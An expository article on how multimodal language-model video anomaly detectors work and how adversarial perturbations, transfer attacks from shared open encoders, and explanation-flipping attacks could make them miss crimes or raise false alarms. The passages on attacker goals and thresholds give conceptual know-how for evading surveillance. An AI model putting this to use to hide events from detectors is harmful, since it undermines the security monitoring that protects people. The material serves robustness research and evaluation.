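# Adversarial robustness of multimodal large language models used for video anomaly detection

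## How multimodal models find anomalies in video

Video anomaly detection is the task of finding which frames of a video show an abnormal event, such as a fight, a theft or a road accident. It is mainly used in surveillance, where cameras record far more footage than people can watch. For years the detectors were neural networks that researchers trained on anomaly footage. Newer detectors use a multimodal large language model (MLLM), a language model that also takes images or video as input and answers in text. An MLLM has already learned a good deal about what fights and accidents look like, so it can often detect anomalies without training on anomaly data, and it can also describe what is wrong in the scene. The adversarial robustness of such a detector is its ability to keep giving correct answers when somebody has altered the video to fool it.

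### The task, the labels and the datasets

*VERA* (Ye, Liu and He, 2024) describes the usual form of the task. Annotators label each frame 1 if it belongs to an abnormal event and 0 if it does not. The detector gives each frame an anomaly score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for frames that look more abnormal, and these scores are evaluated against the labels. To generate alarms, an operator picks a threshold between 0 and 1.

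Whether something is abnormal depends on where it happens. *AnyAnomaly* (Ahn, Jo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a detector trained on campus footage, where people are normal and cars are not. When used on a road, the detector still flags cars.

Labeling individual frames takes a lot of work, because somebody has to watch every video and mark where the event starts and stops. Much of the field therefore trains with weak supervision, which uses one label for each whole video and none for its frames. In *VadCLIP*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) label a video 1 if at least one of its frames is abnormal. The model then has to learn from that label which parts of the video are abnormal. Other researchers train on normal videos only, or on videos with no labels at all. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Training-free Video Anomaly Detection*, Zanella, Menapace and colleagues (2024)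 object that all these approaches tie the detector to the kind of footage it was trained on (daylight scenes, for example, when the camera also runs at night), and that privacy concerns can prevent anyone from collecting more.

Most results in the field come from a handful of datasets. *Holmes-VAU* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes UCF-Crime as 1,900 untrimmed surveillance videos, totalling 128 hours, with 13 classes of anomaly such as abuse, fighting, shooting and explosions. XD-Violence has 4,754 videos, totalling 217 hours, from films, games and car cameras as well as surveillance, with six classes of anomaly. ShanghaiTech is campus footage in which the anomalies include fights, but also bicycles, skateboards and people running. A detector can do well on one of these datasets and badly on another simply because they count different things as anomalies.

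### One clip from camera to score

In one video from the UCF-Crime dataset, a man tries to steal money from a laundromat's washing machines and the police arrest him. Ye and colleagues ran this video through their detector, VERA, which uses InternVL2-8B, an open MLLM with 8 billion parameters. Other systems that feed video to an MLLM start with much the same steps.

The average test video in UCF-Crime lasts a little over two minutes, or nearly 4,000 frames at 30 frames a second, which is too many to feed into the model. VERA marks points at regular intervals along the video, opens a 10-second window around each point, and samples 8 evenly spaced frames from the window's 300. The other 292 frames don't affect that window's answer, though an overlapping window may sample some of them. Sampling can miss an event altogether. *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language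 Models* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows a UCF-Crime video whose brief anomaly fell between the sampled frames, and every branch of the paper's detector classed the video as normal.

Each sampled frame goes through the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns frames into numerical features. Zhang and colleagues, whose own system uses a smaller InternVL2, explain that the encoder divides the frame into patches and returns one vector (a list of numbers) for each patch, plus a "class token", a vector that represents the whole frame. A connector, which they call a projector, then maps the visual vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model processes the converted vectors and the words of the prompt together as one sequence. It produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token's probability depends on the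 whole sequence so far.

VERA asks the MLLM whether each window contains an anomaly and requests a one-sentence explanation. The verdict, recorded as 1 or 0, is a crude anomaly score with an AUROC of 76.10% on UCF-Crime (AUROC is the chance that a random abnormal frame scores above a random normal one, so 50% is guessing). The remaining gains come from calculations made after the MLLM has finished. Ye and colleagues first replace each window's verdict with a weighted average of the verdicts on the windows that look most like it, with weights that grow exponentially with visual similarity. If sₖ is the similarity of window k, yₖ its verdict and τ a constant that sets how sharply the weights differ, the new score is Σ yₖ·exp(sₖ/τ) divided by Σ exp(sₖ/τ). This raises AUROC to 84.53%, and smoothing the scores over time raises it to 85.48%. Multiplying each frame's score by a bell curve centred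 on the middle frame of the video brings the final AUROC to 86.55%.

That last step is hard to justify outside a benchmark, because the curve is centered on the middle of the video regardless of when the event happens, and a live camera feed has no middle. Ye and colleagues present the step as a way to capture how an event builds up and dies down, but it improves the benchmark result by only a point. In the laundromat video, the final score climbs gradually to nearly 1 as the police arrest the man.

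### Getting a score out of a language model

The designs differ mostly in which component produces the anomaly score, which matters for robustness because an attacker has to change that score.

Zanella and colleagues built LAVAD, the first language-based detector that needs no training. A captioning model, BLIP-2, describes every sixteenth frame in a sentence. A text-only language model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, then scores the scene using only these captions. The prompt tells the model to act as a law enforcement agency and give a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

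Done naively, this works poorly. With the raw caption of each single frame, AUROC on UCF-Crime lay between 58.74% and 64.08% across five versions of BLIP-2 and two language models. Zanella and colleagues blame the captions, some of which came out broken while others left out what mattered. In one video of a shooting, a caption from inside the abnormal stretch failed to describe it, and the language model accordingly gave the frame a low score. Their repairs work on the text and the scores and leave the models alone:

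- An image-text matching model compares each frame with every caption in the video, and the best-fitting caption replaces the original.
- The language model condenses the captions of a 10-second window into a short summary and grades the summary, so that the grade rests on a sequence of events instead of a still.
- The final score is a weighted average of the grades of the ten summaries that best match the footage around the frame, much as in VERA.

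With all of these repairs, LAVAD reaches 80.28%, and removing any one of them lowers that by 3.8 to 7.6 points. But LAVAD is slow. *Geometry-Aware Semantic Reasoning for Training Free Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 2.03 seconds per frame for LAVAD and 1.69 for its own system, which also uses the soundtrack.

A simpler method is to give the frames to an MLLM and ask it directly whether they show anything abnormal. The wording of the question matters a great deal. In tests by Ye and colleagues, InternVL2-8B scored 65.03% when asked "Are there any abnormal events in the video?" and 53.05%, barely better than guessing, when asked "Describe the video and is there any anomaly?" The second prompt seems to do worse because "anomaly" is too vague a term for the model to look for in an image.

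AnyAnomaly has the user name the event to look for, such as "bicycle" or "fighting". The prompt tells the MLLM to grade from 0 to 1 how clearly the event is present and to give a short reason. Surveillance frames show small figures against large backgrounds, and a single frame cannot show movement, so Ahn and colleagues query the MLLM three times for each short segment of video, each time with a different image. The first image is the frame that best fits the user's text according to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The second is the same frame with everything except the matching regions dimmed. The third is a two-by-two grid that shows the same part of the scene at four successive moments. The anomaly score is a weighted sum of the three grades.

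On ShanghaiTech videos that Ahn and colleagues sorted by event type, the average AUROC rose from 78.01% with a plain frame-by-frame question to 85.72%. It reached 98.06% for fighting but only 60.11% for running, perhaps because four still frames do little to distinguish running from walking.

VERA keeps the open-ended task and searches for better questions. Ye and colleagues use the same frozen MLLM in two roles. As a learner, it predicts whether each training video contains an anomaly, with the current list of questions in its prompt. As an optimizer, it receives the frames, those predictions and the correct video-level labels, and rewrites the list. This process repeats for up to ten passes over the training set, and VERA keeps the list with the highest validation accuracy. For UCF-Crime, the final list has five questions in ordinary English about people, vehicles or objects out of their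 typical positions, visible damage, and unusual sounds. The question about sounds is odd, since the model receives only silent frames. The learned questions give the 86.55% mentioned above, compared with 81.15% for a hand-written starting question and 78.81% for no questions.

Whether VERA counts as training-free depends on the definition. It needs labelled anomaly videos, so it is not zero-shot in the strict sense of using a pretrained model with no training on anomaly data. *No Need For Real Anomaly* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists it as weakly supervised. *The Evolution of Video Anomaly Detection* (2025), a survey, counts methods that use labels but train no model as training-free. The strict sense is more useful for comparing scores, because labels help whether or not they are used to train a model.

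Zhang and colleagues instead trained the model for Holmes-VAU. They assembled more than 70,000 captions, judgements and analyses of UCF-Crime and XD-Violence footage and fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter InternVL2 on them to describe anomalies and explain their causes. A small separate network called the anomaly scorer, not the language model, computes the anomaly score from the class token of every sixteenth frame. They trained this scorer on frame-level labels, which is stronger supervision than most of its competitors had, and it reaches 88.96% on UCF-Crime.

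The scorer also determines which frames the language model receives. Holmes-VAU keeps a running total of the anomaly scores along the video and picks 16 frames at equal steps of that total, so high-scoring stretches supply more of the frames. It adds a small constant to each score so that low-scoring stretches still count. The alarm and the explanation come from separate networks, so an attack might cause one to fail without the other. But both networks use the same vision encoder, and when the scorer misses an event, the language model will probably receive few frames of it.

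VadCLIP is a useful comparison because it is a vision-language model (VLM) like the other systems, but it has no language model that generates answers. It is built on CLIP alone. CLIP's developers trained its image encoder and text encoder on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs from the web, so that matching pairs end up close together in a shared space and mismatched pairs far apart. VadCLIP encodes labels such as "fighting" and "road accident" as text, encodes the video frames as images, and measures how close each frame is to each label. A parallel branch computes an anomaly score from the visual features only. Wu and colleagues kept CLIP frozen and used weak supervision to train only small additions that relate frames to one another over time and adapt the wording of the labels.

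VadCLIP, which makes small additions to CLIP, reaches 88.02% on UCF-Crime. Those additions seem to account for most of this performance. Zanella and colleagues got 53.16% using CLIP without them, by comparing each frame with descriptions of a standard scene and a suspicious one.

### Scores on clean video in 2026

Zero-shot detectors have improved rather little on UCF-Crime since LAVAD. *Cog-VADU* (Wani, Atito and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.54% for a system that leads a frozen 7-billion-parameter MLLM through fixed steps (observe, describe, reason, assess severity, choose a category, score) and copies its conclusions about each segment into the prompt for the next. Dai and colleagues reach 82.18% with LAVIDA. They train parts of the system, but on artificial anomalies, which they create by taking image and video datasets in which annotators have outlined ordinary objects and labeling some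 of those objects as anomalies. In their comparison, AnyAnomaly scores 80.7%, and *EventVAD* (2025), which divides the video into events before scoring it, reaches 82.03%.

| System | What produces the score | Anomaly data in training | AUROC on UCF-Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVAD (Zanella and colleagues) | Text-only language model grading captions | None | 80.28% |
| Cog-VADU (Wani and colleagues) | MLLM reasoning in fixed steps | None | 80.54% |
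| AnyAnomaly (Ahn and colleagues) | MLLM grading a named event | None | 80.7% |
| LAVIDA (Dai and colleagues) | Decoder that takes features from an MLLM | Synthetic anomalies only | 82.18% |
| VERA (Ye and colleagues) | MLLM verdicts, then averaging | Video-level labels, used to write questions | 86.55% |
| VadCLIP (Wu and colleagues) | Classifier and text matching on CLIP features | Video-level labels | 88.02% |
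| Holmes-VAU (Zhang and colleagues) | Separate scorer on encoder features | Frame-level labels | 88.96% |

Progress is clearer on datasets other than UCF-Crime. On XD-Violence, Wani and colleagues report an AUROC of 90.15%, compared with 85.36% for LAVAD. On ShanghaiTech, LAVIDA scores 85.28% and AnyAnomaly 79.7%. Dai and colleagues suspect that results on UCF-Crime lag because MLLMs struggle to make out what is in its low-resolution videos.

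Another possibility is that the labels are wrong. Wani and colleagues found that annotators had often labelled the cause of an event, such as a gunshot, but not its effects, such as victims collapsing. They relabelled both datasets to cover the whole chain, which increased the number of abnormal frames in UCF-Crime by 39.1%. On the new labels, Cog-VADU's score rises to 86.06%. This result calls for a little caution because Wani and colleagues also built the detector that gains most from the new labels, but LAVAD improves too, from 80.28% to 83.80%.

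Some published figures are much higher but measure something else. Kim and colleagues report 92.90% on UCF-Crime for a training-free detector, but it gives one score to a whole video, which is easier than locating the abnormal frames. In their tests, a 7-billion-parameter MLLM asked directly to judge each video from 32 frames raised no false alarms but found only 51% of the abnormal videos, even though nobody was trying to hide anything.

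Cog-VADU and the detector of Kim and colleagues both run on small open models, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the strongest MLLMs of late 2026 would perform. They do apply to the kind of model that a camera operator could plausibly afford to run all day and that an attacker can download.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to the input to cause the model to make a mistake. Without a limit, the attacker could paint the whole frame black, so researchers set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. *FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack as a search for the input x′, within distance ε of the original x, that maximizes the model's error. Pixel values in ordinary video run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 0.5/255 allows a change of half a brightness level,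 which no viewer would notice.

Changes that small can matter because an attacker can use the gradient to choose them. For a given frame, the gradient of the anomaly score gives the rate at which the score would rise or fall if each pixel value alone went up slightly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 such values. An attacker who has the gradient knows which way to change each value and can change them all at once, so that tiny effects add up to a large one. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, repeats such steps while keeping the total change within the budget.

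The attacker's goal has to be adapted for anomaly detection, because a detector can either raise false alarms or miss real events. Nafez and colleagues cause both errors in the same video by raising the anomaly scores of normal frames and lowering those of abnormal frames. An attacker trying to hide a crime would presumably want only the missed events.

How an attacker gets a gradient depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, they have the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient exactly. Even with this access, LAVAD is harder to attack than VERA. VERA's path from pixels to the probability of a "yes" is continuous, but LAVAD's is interrupted by captions, which are discrete text. An attacker would have to target LAVAD's captioning model and hope that a bad caption leads to a bad score.

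In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and can at most submit videos and observe the resulting scores or alarms. Many attackers of a real surveillance system could not do even that. They would be left with a transfer attack, a black-box attack in which they craft the perturbation on a model they have and use it against the target, hoping that both models err in the same way. There is some reason to think this could work against the detectors above, because they share many public components. An attacker may therefore have an exact copy of an operator's vision encoder without ever having seen the operator's prompts or thresholds. VERA and Holmes-VAU both use InternVL2; AnyAnomaly and VadCLIP both use CLIP; and LAVAD, VERA and Cog-VADU all use ImageBind, an encoder for images, video and text, when they average their scores.

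## What a robust detector must keep stable

An MLLM-based detector can give its operator a ranking of frames from least to most suspicious, an alarm when a score passes a threshold, and an explanation in words. An attack can damage any one of these without affecting the other two. Researchers mostly measure the ranking because AUROC, the field's usual metric, depends only on it.

### Four frames and a threshold

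To compute AUROC, compare every abnormal frame with every normal frame. A pair counts as 1 if the abnormal frame has the higher score, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 otherwise. AUROC is the average over all pairs. If s⁺ is the score of a random abnormal frame and s⁻ that of a random normal one, then

AUROC = Pr(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ Pr(s⁺ = s⁻).

Suppose a video has two normal frames, with scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and two abnormal frames, with scores of 0.7 and 0.9. In all four pairs of a normal and an abnormal frame, the abnormal frame scores higher, so AUROC is 1 (100%). An alarm threshold of 0.5 also classifies every frame correctly. Suppose an attacker can then move any score by up to 0.35.

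| Attacker's aim | Normal frames | Abnormal frames | AUROC | Errors at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.90 | 1 | None |
| Hide events | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.55 | 1 | One missed frame |
| Raise false alarms | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.70, 0.90 | 1 | One false alarm |
| Both | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.35, 0.55 | 0.375 | One missed frame, one false alarm |

In the last row, the abnormal frame at 0.35 scores below both normal frames. The one at 0.55 scores above the normal frame at 0.45 and ties with the other, so the total is 1.5 points out of 4.

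An attacker who only hides events makes the detector miss half of the abnormal frames, but AUROC does not change. The closest normal and abnormal frames start with scores 0.5 apart. Moving one score by 0.35 cannot reverse their order, but moving both towards each other can, because this can close a gap of up to 0.7. The alarm is more fragile than the ranking because the frame at 0.7 only has to lose a little over 0.2 to fall below the threshold.

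An AUROC of 1 means that some threshold still separates the abnormal frames from the normal ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch both hidden frames without a false alarm. But the operator has to choose the threshold beforehand and cannot know that this hour of footage needs a different one. An attack can also lower AUROC without changing any alarm, for example by pushing an abnormal frame that the detector already misses from 0.4 down to 0.05.

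The example is simplified. Real attackers change pixels, and the same pixel budget may move one frame's score by 0.05 and another's by 0.8, so a frame that scores 0.9 is not necessarily harder to push below the threshold than one that scores 0.7.

Even without an attacker, a detector with a respectable AUROC can raise too many false alarms to be usable. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested older detectors that have no language model and score a frame by how far its features lie from those of normal training frames. When the training and test footage came from the same dataset, AUROC averaged 70.4%. At the threshold that caught 90% of abnormal frames, the median detector falsely flagged about 26,400 frames an hour at 10 frames a second, or nearly three quarters of the frames in an uneventful hour. A real system would merge neighbouring flagged frames into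 one alarm and so send fewer alerts, but the alarm would still be on most of the time.

AUROC also doesn't measure how early a detector flags an event. *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that AUROC treats frames as independent, although an anomaly is usually a continuous event that the operator wants to catch early. Hiding the first ten seconds of a robbery from the detector could lower AUROC by the same amount as hiding the last ten, but only the first attack would delay the alarm and give the robber more time to leave.

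AUROC also depends on which frames the comparison includes. Overall AUROC uses all test videos, while within-anomaly AUROC uses only the videos that contain an anomaly. Nafez and colleagues report both, and the difference can be large on clean video. PromptMIL, the model they train in the first stage of FrameShield, has an overall AUROC of 90.3% on TAD, a dataset of traffic footage, but a within-anomaly AUROC of 55.7%. It is good at telling videos with accidents from videos without them, but barely better than guessing at finding the accident within a video. An attack can therefore remove little localization ability, even if overall AUROC falls sharply.

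### Three kinds of attacker

A thief may want to hide an event from the detector. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) calls this an integrity attack, in which harmful cases get through as false negatives. An availability attack aims to make the system useless by causing so many errors that people stop relying on it. In the paper's example, if a spam filter blocks enough legitimate mail, the user will probably switch it off, and then the spam arrives too. A security guard might similarly mute a camera's alerts after too many false alarms, so a patient thief could also benefit from causing them.

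The attacker who does both is mainly a researcher's tool. At each step, the attack of Nafez and colleagues moves every pixel of the video V by a small amount α:

V ← V + Y · α · sign(∇S)

Here ∇S is the gradient of the anomaly scores, and Y is +1 for normal frames and −1 for abnormal ones. The attacker needs to know which frames are abnormal, which is easy with a labelled dataset and not too hard for someone planning the crime. This attack is a sensible stress test for a ranking because it reverses pairs that a one-sided attack cannot, as in the four-frame example. But a low AUROC under this attack doesn't measure how many events a thief could hide. This also applies to the figures well below 50% that Nafez and colleagues obtained for Holmes-VAU and LAVAD.

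A thief needs to fool the detector on only one video. UCF-Crime has 140 abnormal test videos. If an attacker took one with an average number of abnormal frames and moved all of those frames from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the attack would succeed completely, but overall AUROC would fall by only 1/140, or about 0.7 percentage points. To measure this threat, researchers would have to count the events that the detector misses at a fixed threshold because of the attack.

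### The answer and the probabilities behind it

With an MLLM there is a further complication, because the model's answer is not the only score available. Before it writes "Yes" or "No", the model assigns a probability to each. Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, compared two ways of turning these probabilities into an anomaly score. Let p(a) be the probability of answer a, rescaled so that the allowed answers sum to 1, and let v(a) be the anomaly value of that answer between 0 and 1, with "No" worth 0 and "Yes" worth 1. Then:

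- Decoded-answer score = v(a*), where a* is the most probable answer.
- Probability-weighted score = Σ v(a) · p(a), summed over all allowed answers.

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.56 for one clip and 0.94 for another, both clips get a decoded-answer score of 1. Their probability-weighted scores are 0.56 and 0.94, so the second clip still ranks higher.

Song and Lee tested four open VLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven answer scales, from yes/no to grades between 0.0 and 9.0 in steps of 0.1. Each comparison used the same model, frames, prompt and probabilities, so any difference comes from the scoring rule. They measured AUROC on UCF-Crime and average precision (AP) on XD-Violence. AP averages precision, the share of flagged frames that are abnormal, as lowering the threshold catches more of the abnormal frames. The table gives averages over the four models.

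| Answer scale | UCF-Crime AUROC, decoded | UCF-Crime AUROC, weighted | XD-Violence AP, decoded | XD-Violence AP, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 72.20% | 85.32% | 49.44% | 68.98% |
| 0 to 9, whole numbers | 78.71% | 84.38% | 58.71% | 66.94% |
| 0.0 to 9.0, in tenths | 79.73% | 84.22% | 60.22% | 66.85% |
| Mean of all seven scales | 76.95% | 84.61% | 56.17% | 67.15% |

Weighting improved results by an average of 7.66 points on UCF-Crime and 10.97 on XD-Violence. It helped in all 56 video comparisons, although five of the 28 gains on UCF-Crime were small enough to be due to chance.

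Most of the gain comes from breaking ties. With decoded answers, 31.32% of the pairs of abnormal and normal frames in UCF-Crime had equal scores, compared with 0.23% with weighting. Song and Lee tested this by keeping the order given by the decoded answers and using the probabilities only to sort frames with the same answer. This recovered about 95% of the average gain on both datasets. The two binary scales raise this average because their recovery is 100% by construction, but recovery on the other five is still about 91%. Finer scales don't solve the problem because the models use few of the available grades, on average 13.5 out of 91.

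Smoothing scores over time also breaks ties, and heavy smoothing shrank the gap on UCF-Crime to 2.28 points. This may explain part of the large improvement VERA gets from averaging its yes/no verdicts.

Tied scores can also distort the measurement. UCF-Crime's original evaluation code processes tied frames one at a time, as if their scores differed. In the last row of the four-frame example, this would give an AUROC of 0.25 or 0.5, depending on which tied frame came first, whereas half credit for ties gives 0.375. For decoded answers on UCF-Crime, the highest and lowest possible results were 31.32 points apart on average. A comparison of results before and after an attack is hard to interpret unless both figures treat ties the same way.

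Song and Lee used only clean video, so what follows about attacks is inference. With two possible answers, decoding is the same as applying a threshold of 0.5 to the probability-weighted score. An attack that lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.94 to 0.56 leaves the decoded answer unchanged, so a test that records only answers would miss the drop. A further drop to 0.49 changes the decoded score from 1 to 0. Robustness tests should therefore record the probabilities even when the detector uses only the answers.

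Weighting doesn't necessarily make a detector harder to fool. A white-box attacker can compute the probabilities whichever rule the operator uses. A black-box attacker might even benefit from weighting if the system displays its scores, because a drop from 0.94 to 0.91 shows that an attempt is working even when the detector's answer would still be "Yes".

Weighting also doesn't remove the need for a well-chosen threshold. If at most 1% of normal UCF-Crime frames may raise an alarm, the best possible threshold catches 16.46% of abnormal frames with weighted scores and 1.00% with decoded answers. Even with weighted scores and no attack, the detector misses about five out of six abnormal frames.

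### A detector that always answers "normal"

Stable output alone does not make a detector useful. A detector that gives every frame a score of 0 is perfectly stable, because no perturbation can change its output, but it never detects an anomaly. On UCF-Crime it would still classify about 92% of test frames correctly, because only about 8% are abnormal. Its AUROC would be 50%, because every pair of normal and abnormal frames is tied.

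Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* that zero-shot MLLMs lean towards "normal". A detector that misses most events on clean video has few detections for an attack to suppress, so it can look robust to attacks that hide events, which are the ones that matter most. The size of the drop under attack is therefore misleading on its own. A detector that falls from 95% to 70% loses more than one that falls from 52% to 50%, but it is still the better detector. Evaluations need to report clean performance alongside performance under attack. For alarms, the useful measure is the number of events that the detector caught before the attack and still catches during it.

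A model that nearly always answers "No" may still have useful information in its probabilities. Song and Lee found that, among the UCF-Crime frames for which a model answered "No", its probabilities still ranked abnormal frames above normal ones with an AUROC of between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. An attacker could presumably destroy that ranking without changing any of the model's answers.

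### When the score holds and the explanation fails

Suppose a detector gives a robbery an anomaly score of 0.9 and describes a man threatening a cashier. After an adversarial attack, the score is still 0.9, but the detector describes a customer who has collapsed. The ranking and the alarm are unchanged, but the operator sends an ambulance instead of the police. If the false description were harmless, the operator might dismiss a correct alarm.

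An explanation must stay true, but its wording can change, since an MLLM can describe one scene correctly in many ways. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Representation–Behavior Alignment for Explainable Weakly-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, distinguish whether an explanation supports the model's own verdict from whether it matches a human-checked description of the clip. The explanation that the customer collapsed supports the verdict, because a collapse is also abnormal, but it doesn't match the description.

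The clearest evidence that an attack can change one output without changing the other comes from still images. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked CLIP's heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that best match a text. In one example, CLIP still classifies a picture as a bench after the heatmap moves from the bench to the background. The attack works because CLIP classifies the image from the class token, but the heatmap comes from the patch vectors. The attack uses the model's gradients to push the patch vectors towards a false text and penalizes any change in the classification. On ImageNet photographs, the regions highlighted before and after the attack overlapped by only 45% to 55% (shared area divided by combined area), while no predicted probability changed by more than 0.004. The effect was weaker on Flickr30k, another set of photographs,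 where the overlap was 73% to 87%.

This attack changes heatmaps rather than generated text, and nobody has run it on a video anomaly detector. But Holmes-VAU's anomaly scorer also uses only the class token, so an attacker might be able to change the language model's description while keeping the anomaly score nearly the same.

When a model gives its verdict first, its written explanation can also follow that verdict rather than the video. Huang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B, an open MLLM, label four-frame clips "Normal" or "Abnormal" and then describe the evidence. Without intervention, the model's explanations supported its verdict 78.2% of the time, as judged by another language model. The researchers then reversed the verdict, left the frames unchanged and let the model continue. In 86.1% of cases, it wrote an explanation that supported the false verdict and matched the reference description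 poorly. This rate fell to 36.7% after they adjusted two of the model's attention layers so that its verdicts made better use of its internal features.

Although this edit changed the text rather than the pixels, it suggests that an attacker who flips the first word of the answer would often get a supporting explanation with no extra work. An operator who reads the explanation to check the verdict would then find that the two agree.

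## Ordinary noise and worst-case perturbations

Surveillance cameras can produce bad video even when nobody is attacking the system. Rain gets on the lens, the light fades at dusk, and the recorder compresses the footage to save space. Researchers call this benign noise because nobody chose it to fool the detector. A detector that copes with benign noise may still fail on the much fainter changes an attacker makes.

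### Average error and largest error

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VisMoDAI*, define robustness to benign noise as a model's average accuracy over a set of degradations, each weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the real world. The same definition in terms of error is

Benign error = E[ ℓ(F(c(x)), y) ].

Here x is a video, y its correct label, F the detector and c a degradation such as fog or blur. The error ℓ can be as simple as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. E is the average over both videos and degradations. For adversarial robustness, the average is over videos only:

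Adversarial error = E[ max ℓ(F(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over every δ such that |δᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

For each video, the maximum picks out the most damaging perturbation δ within the budget ε.

Benign error depends on how often each kind of noise occurs where the camera is. Fog should count for more at a harbour than in a stairwell, so the same detector can be robust in one place and not in the other. Adversarial error does not depend on how often a perturbation occurs, so an attack succeeds even if only one perturbation in a trillion fools the detector.

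Adversarial error is guaranteed to be at least as large as benign error only if every benign degradation stays within the attacker's budget. Fog can change pixel values by dozens of brightness levels, whereas Nafez and colleagues mostly allow their attacker half a level. A detector that resists their attack could therefore still fail in fog.

### Why random noise cancels and an attack adds up

Consider a very simple detector whose anomaly score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, s(x) = w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ. Adding a perturbation δ shifts the score by w·δ. Now compare two perturbations that both change every pixel value by exactly ε:

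- With random noise, a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down. The average shift is zero, and its typical size (the root mean square) is ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ = √(Σ wᵢ²).
- In the worst case, each value moves in whichever direction raises the score, so δᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ). The shift is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = Σ |wᵢ|.

Suppose there are only two pixel values, with weights 3 and −4, and ε is 1. The four possible coin-toss results shift the score by 7, 1, −1 and −7, a typical size of 5. The attacker picks the result that shifts it by 7. This advantage is small with two values but grows with more, because random changes increasingly cancel while the attacker's changes all add up.

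If the d weights follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is √(2/π)·σ, or about 0.8σ. Then ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8σd and ‖w‖₂ is about σ√d, so the worst-case shift is about 0.8√d times the typical random shift. A colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so this factor is about 310 for one frame and about 1,070 for twelve.

Suppose random noise of ±10 brightness levels typically moves a frame's score by 0.01, which no operator would notice. An attacker who can change each value by at most half a level can then move the score by about 0.155, which could be enough to cancel an alarm. Random noise would have to change every value by about 155 levels out of 255 to have the same effect.

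Random noise has less than a 1 in 10²⁰⁰ chance of producing even a tenth of the worst-case shift on one frame, according to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random terms. Testing the detector on more videos with random noise would therefore not reveal its vulnerability to the attack.

Real networks differ from this picture in several ways. Their sensitivity may be concentrated in a few parts of the frame, such as the people. If only 1% of the pixel values matter, the factor for one frame drops from 310 to 31. Networks are also nonlinear. The gradient replaces the weights and changes with the frame, so the arithmetic is only reliable for small perturbations. This is why PGD recomputes the gradient at every step. Finally, an anomaly score must stay between 0 and 1, which may limit a large shift.

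Ordinary noise also changes pixels less independently than coin tosses would. Fog brightens thousands of neighbouring pixels together, so its effects don't cancel as independent changes tend to, and a dirty lens spoils the same part of every frame. Ordinary noise can therefore do much more damage than the linear example suggests.

In the linear example, the factor is higher for twelve frames only because independent noise averages out better over more frames. A detector that averages the scores of twelve similar frames is no easier to attack than one that scores a single frame, although a detector that adds the scores would be easier to attack. Nafez and colleagues found that Holmes-VAU, which received twelve frames at once in their test, did slightly worse under attack than LAVAD, and they attribute this to its larger input. But the two systems also use different encoders and language models,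 so comparing them cannot show how much the number of frames matters.

### Fog, low contrast and bad audio

*RobustA* (AlMarri, Liaqat and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed noise test on video anomaly detectors. The "multimodal data" in its subtitle means video with sound. The three detectors tested, XDVioDet, HyperVD and RTFM, are small networks with no language model. They receive visual features from I3D, an older video network, and audio features from the VGGish network.

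The researchers trained the detectors on clean XD-Violence footage, then applied eight types of visual corruption and eight types of audio corruption to the 800 test videos. They varied the share of corrupted videos from none to all. The table shows average precision for XDVioDet when every test video had the same type of corruption, with and without their proposed defence.

| Change to every test video | XDVioDet | XDVioDet with the defence |
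|---|---|---|
| None | 78.36% | 80.00% |
| Brightness | 73.76% | 74.72% |
| Motion blur | 69.46% | 73.08% |
| Fog | 58.70% | 67.97% |
| Contrast | 52.47% | 69.21% |
| Average of eight visual faults | 65.61% | 72.36% |
| Average of eight audio faults | 65.94% | 68.56% |
| Sound removed | 69.10% | 72.55% |
| Picture removed | 49.50% | 67.15% |

The type of fault matters. Changing the brightness lowers XDVioDet's score by less than 5 points, but changing the contrast leaves the score only 3 points higher than with no picture at all. An average over degradations can therefore look acceptable even when one of them makes the detector nearly useless, which is a problem if a camera regularly encounters that degradation.

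All eight audio faults lowered XDVioDet's result by more than removing the soundtrack did. The defence is meant to limit this harm by scoring sound and picture separately and giving less weight to whichever looks unlike the clean training data. It improved most results, but every audio fault still did more harm than removing the soundtrack, so the weighting evidently didn't discount bad sound enough.

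Noise also narrowed the gap between detectors, so HyperVD would lose most of its benchmark lead on a bad camera. On clean video, it scored 85.60%, more than 7 points above XDVioDet and RTFM. When all test videos had a mixture of visual faults, it scored 73.28%, compared with 71.45% for XDVioDet and 70.43% for RTFM.

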